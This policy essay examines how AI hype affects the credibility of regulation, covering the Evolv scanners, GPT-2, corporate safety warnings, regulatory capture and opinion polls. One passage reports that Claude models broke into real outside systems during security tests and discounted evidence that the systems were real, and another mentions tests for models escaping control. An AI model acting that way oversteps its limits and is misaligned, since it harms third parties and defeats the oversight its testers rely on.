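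The trend may not hold either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may therefore have been unusually easy. Cotra's experience shows the opposite risk, that a forecaster who waits for enough data to confirm a faster trend will underestimate progress whenever it speeds up.

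## What hype does to the credibility of AI policy

People who write AI policy have to rely partly on claims from the companies they would regulate, because those companies know the most about their newest models. An AI policy is credible if the public and legislators believe, with good reason, that it responds to real conditions. Belief alone isn't enough, because voters can also support a rule against a danger that doesn't exist. But the public and legislators don't have to trust the companies to find a policy credible. Someone who distrusts car makers can still accept a seat-belt law, because crash tests and accident records are public.

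Hype can damage the credibility of AI policy by leading officials to act on a false claim, or to ignore a true one because earlier claims turned out to be false.

### The scanner and the false alarm

The school district in Utica, New York, seems to have acted on a false claim when it bought AI scanners from Evolv. The FTC later accused the company of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. According to a 2023 BBC report, the district paid $3.7 million in March 2022. That October, a student got a knife past a scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student. The district concluded that the system wasn't designed to detect knives and put metal detectors in the school instead.

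New York City's police tested Evolv's scanners in subway stations in 2024. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, and gave 118 false alarms, or about ten for every knife. A trial like that costs little, and Utica would have learned more from one than from any brochure.

Officials rarely explain why they did nothing, so it is harder to document cases where they ignored a true warning because of earlier false ones. The evidence from weather forecasting is better. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. AI warnings may work differently, because people soon learn whether a tornado came but can argue for years about whether an AI warning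 was false.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Sceptics call this a false alarm more often than any other AI warning. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, although it had said in February that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was too early for GPT-2, but people did use later models for all three purposes.

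### Are safety warnings marketing?

Critics have drawn a general argument from episodes like this one:

1. AI companies gain when people think their AI is powerful.
2. A warning that AI is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
3. So the companies' warnings are advertising.
4. So the public and officials can ignore them.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, helped inspire the argument with a 2021 essay on "criti-hype". He mostly had in mind academics and journalists who accept a company's inflated account of its product and then warn about the consequences. Other writers extended the idea to the companies' own warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes two further versions. In one, companies issue warnings to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, and in the other, they do so to get rules that shut out their competitors.

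The first premise is mostly true. The second is true only of some warnings. If a company warns that its model can break into banks, the model sounds impressive, but if it warns that its chatbot gives bad medical advice, the product sounds defective. The third premise holds only if the publicity outweighs the lost customers, lawsuits and regulation that a frightening warning can bring. Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a warning can be both good advertising and true.

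If the warnings were only marketing, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that the worry doesn't depend on having a financial stake in AI companies. The figure isn't a good estimate of the risk, though, because academics can also gain from attention to their field, and worried researchers may be more likely to respond.

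Some executives also gave these warnings before they had a company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the technology reporter Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. Sincere people can still exaggerate, but this history makes it much less plausible that the warnings were a marketing plot.

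Companies have also asked for rules that would cost them money. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic called in June 2026 for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. It proposed letting the government block models that failed, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. A company that wanted only to look powerful could have warned about these dangers without proposing such rules.

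The details make this a weaker signal than it looks. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other part of the government could suspend the model. A company that expected to pass the bill's tests might prefer this law to an unpredictable president.

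In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value if development slowed. But signing required little sacrifice, and the letter was far from certain to succeed, so it is better evidence of what the signers believe than of what they would give up.

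The companies' disclosures about their own accidents are harder to explain as advertising. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. These reports do show that the models are good at hacking, but they also show that the companies made careless mistakes, and the victims can contradict a false account. (California requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, so the companies may not have had much choice about some disclosures.)

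Outsiders can also check some warnings directly. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts noted the attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. An official who knows nothing about cryptography can learn a lot from how cryptographers reacted.

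By contrast, Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could end humanity is poor evidence. According to TechSpot, it appeared in the preliminary prospectus for the company's share sale. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders have a harder time suing over risks that were disclosed.

A warning can justify a cheap test even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an official gives a company's warning a 5% chance of being right, and the harm would be $100 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so a $50 million test that would reliably catch the problem is worth buying, even if the chance were only 0.5%. The same warning wouldn't justify a rule that costs $20 billion. People can abuse this reasoning by imagining a disaster large enough to make any rule look worthwhile. That is a reason to start with rules that produce evidence, such as testing requirements,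 and to demand much more evidence for a ban.

### Promises of growth and a race with China

People who oppose AI regulation often argue that it would sacrifice growth or let China win the AI race, and some of them also profit from these claims. Anyone who discounts warnings about AI because they help companies sell it as powerful should discount promises of prosperity at least as much, because powerful AI is even easier to sell when it sounds safe.

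The companies make both kinds of claim at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth, and then calls for slower progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. That figure, about a quarter of the world's annual output, is what a company would sell if every possible customer bought, not a forecast of its sales.

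Anyone who cites a large growth forecast to oppose a rule has to show that the rule would reduce growth, and that the lost growth would be worth more than the harm prevented. Audits and incident reports would probably cause very little delay, but a long delay could be expensive if the promises about AI are right. If a new generation of AI would add $1 trillion a year to the economy (an invented figure), holding it back for 90 days would cost about $250 billion, and some patients would die waiting for cures. If Amodei's optimism about medicine is justified, the slowdown he calls for would delay large benefits, so his case for it depends on the dangers being serious as well.

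The argument about China likewise assumes that regulation would slow American companies significantly, that Chinese companies wouldn't slow down too, and that arriving first brings a lasting advantage. Fortune (2026) reported in January that advocates of deregulation tend to justify it as necessary to keep pace with China. In July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks made this case. He wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

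Kimi K3 is real evidence that China is close enough for a long American pause to matter. But the United States had no federal licensing of AI models when Kimi K3 was released, so light regulation hadn't kept China far behind. Claims about a race with a rival country have also been badly wrong before. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the Air Force stood to get more money if people believed the warnings. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers, fewer than the United States had.

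Supporters of regulation also cite the AI race. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and he wants to stop China from buying advanced chips. Blocking those sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while chip-makers that want to sell to China would gain if the sales were allowed. Because both sides have interests at stake, officials need to check how large the lead is and how much delay each rule would likely cause.

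### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry and limit how fast AI could improve itself. VandeHei and Allen report that this limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one.

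Amodei argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, because a single company that broke them could endanger everyone. A company that spends three months on safety loses ground to one that doesn't, so even careful executives will feel pressure to hurry. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Anthropic says it has already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January. If so, it has given up some time while its rivals were free to continue, which is more persuasive than an essay. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

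Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that serves the industry it was meant to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Sacks's case depends on fixed compliance costs, which big laboratories can absorb and small ones can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

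Anthropic's draft bill makes this a practical worry. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the leading models are trained with about 100 times as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups would cross a fixed threshold.

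Sacks also offers an alternative. In September he told the companies that if they feared superintelligence they could agree not to build it, without an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has a big advantage where hype is common, because a court can look at harm that has already happened and nobody has to believe a forecast. But it works badly for the disasters Amodei has in mind, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and compensation doesn't help people who have died.

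The charge of capture is about who gains from a rule, and doesn't show that the danger is false. Sacks himself allowed in March that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). A sincere company and a cynical one might ask for the same law, so the request tells officials little about motive. (Sacks has interests to consider too. He co-founded a venture capital firm, and such firms own the start-ups that would pay for these rules.)

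Some critics on the left accept that AI is dangerous but don't think the companies should decide what to do about it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why Amodei should decide the pace. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Separating these two questions seems right, since legislators can take the warning seriously and still rewrite the bill.

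Sacks's objection to the threshold is the easiest to address. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its main duties to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up wouldn't have to comply merely because computing had become cheap. Congress could copy the revenue test or raise the computing threshold as the leading models use more computing. The broader fear that licensing always protects incumbents is less convincing. Sacks complains that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. If Anthropic opposed changes that spared small competitors, that would be good evidence for Sacks's view.

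### Trust in the companies and support for rules

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% said "not so much" and 3% said they had a lot. Yet 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This distrust hasn't made the public dismiss the case for rules. It may even have increased support for them, since people who trusted the executives would have less reason to want independent standards.

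Other polls have found similar views. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little. Most people in October's AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, which is consistent with these results, though the poll doesn't show which rules they want.

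The promises of growth and victory over China don't seem to have persuaded many people. When Annenberg asked in February and March about AI's effect over the next ten years, 19% expected it to be good for the economy and 38% expected it to be bad. Only 5% thought it would be good for American competition with China, while 43% thought it would be bad and 30% weren't sure.

People have many reasons besides hype for their low trust in AI companies. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey in which nearly half of the young people expected AI to hurt their careers. People who fear for their jobs can dislike AI companies even if they believe the companies' claims.

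YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. People can dislike an industry, such as tobacco, because of what its products do, without feeling that anyone exaggerated how well they work.

Annenberg found that 29% of heavy AI users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The pattern might be reversed if disappointment with oversold products were the main cause of hostility, because heavy users see the most failures. The finding doesn't settle the matter, because people who like AI are more likely to use it, and the question was about AI rather than the executives.

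In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability". Even so, the incoming Democratic leaders of Congress have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. If it does, the companies' lack of credibility will only partly explain the veto, because the president already opposed regulation.

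### Which remedies help?

Some remedies mainly stop officials from acting on false claims, and others mainly help them recognise true warnings.

| Remedy | Against false claims | For true warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trial before a government buys | Strong | Little effect |
| Audits under the White House accord | Moderate, if the standards are strict | Moderate |
| State disclosure laws | Weak | Fairly strong for incidents |
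| FTC inquiry | Strong for claims to consumers | Could discourage candour |
| Clearer disclosure to investors | Moderate | Little effect |
| Independent testing | Strong | Strong |

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Six of them have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. An audit can confirm that a company follows its own safety rules, but that is reassuring only if the rules are good.

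State laws have more force. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours and fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Incident reports give officials a record that doesn't depend on an executive's essays, but someone has to decide what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still haven't settled which attacks it covers.

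The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, and it reportedly wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It can compel companies to hand over internal records, which exposed Presto's false automation figures. However, if companies that report accidents attract more investigations than companies that hide them, others will learn not to report them. The FTC could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than accidents.

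An SEC advisory committee has backed proposals to make companies define "AI" for investors. These would help curb exaggerated claims about products but would do little about safety warnings, because companies already have a legal reason to tell shareholders about every danger.

Independent testing can help with both problems, since the same test can show that a product is exaggerated or that a danger is real. But testers need enough staff and some authority. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan for the federal government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. It found that the centre couldn't block a model, and that developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. A centre with too few staff to meet its deadlines would then have almost no effect.

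The credibility of AI evaluations also depends on who pays for them. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence, a condition that is hard to verify. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which has evaluated Anthropic's work. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. Access can also make an evaluator dependent on a company, because the company can withdraw it after a harsh report.

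The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much it mattered by itself who paid the auditors.

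AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator choosing the testers and guaranteeing their access to the models. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and there are few qualified testers. But this would cost the companies little more than hiring auditors themselves, and a company that wants officials to believe its warnings has a good reason to accept it.
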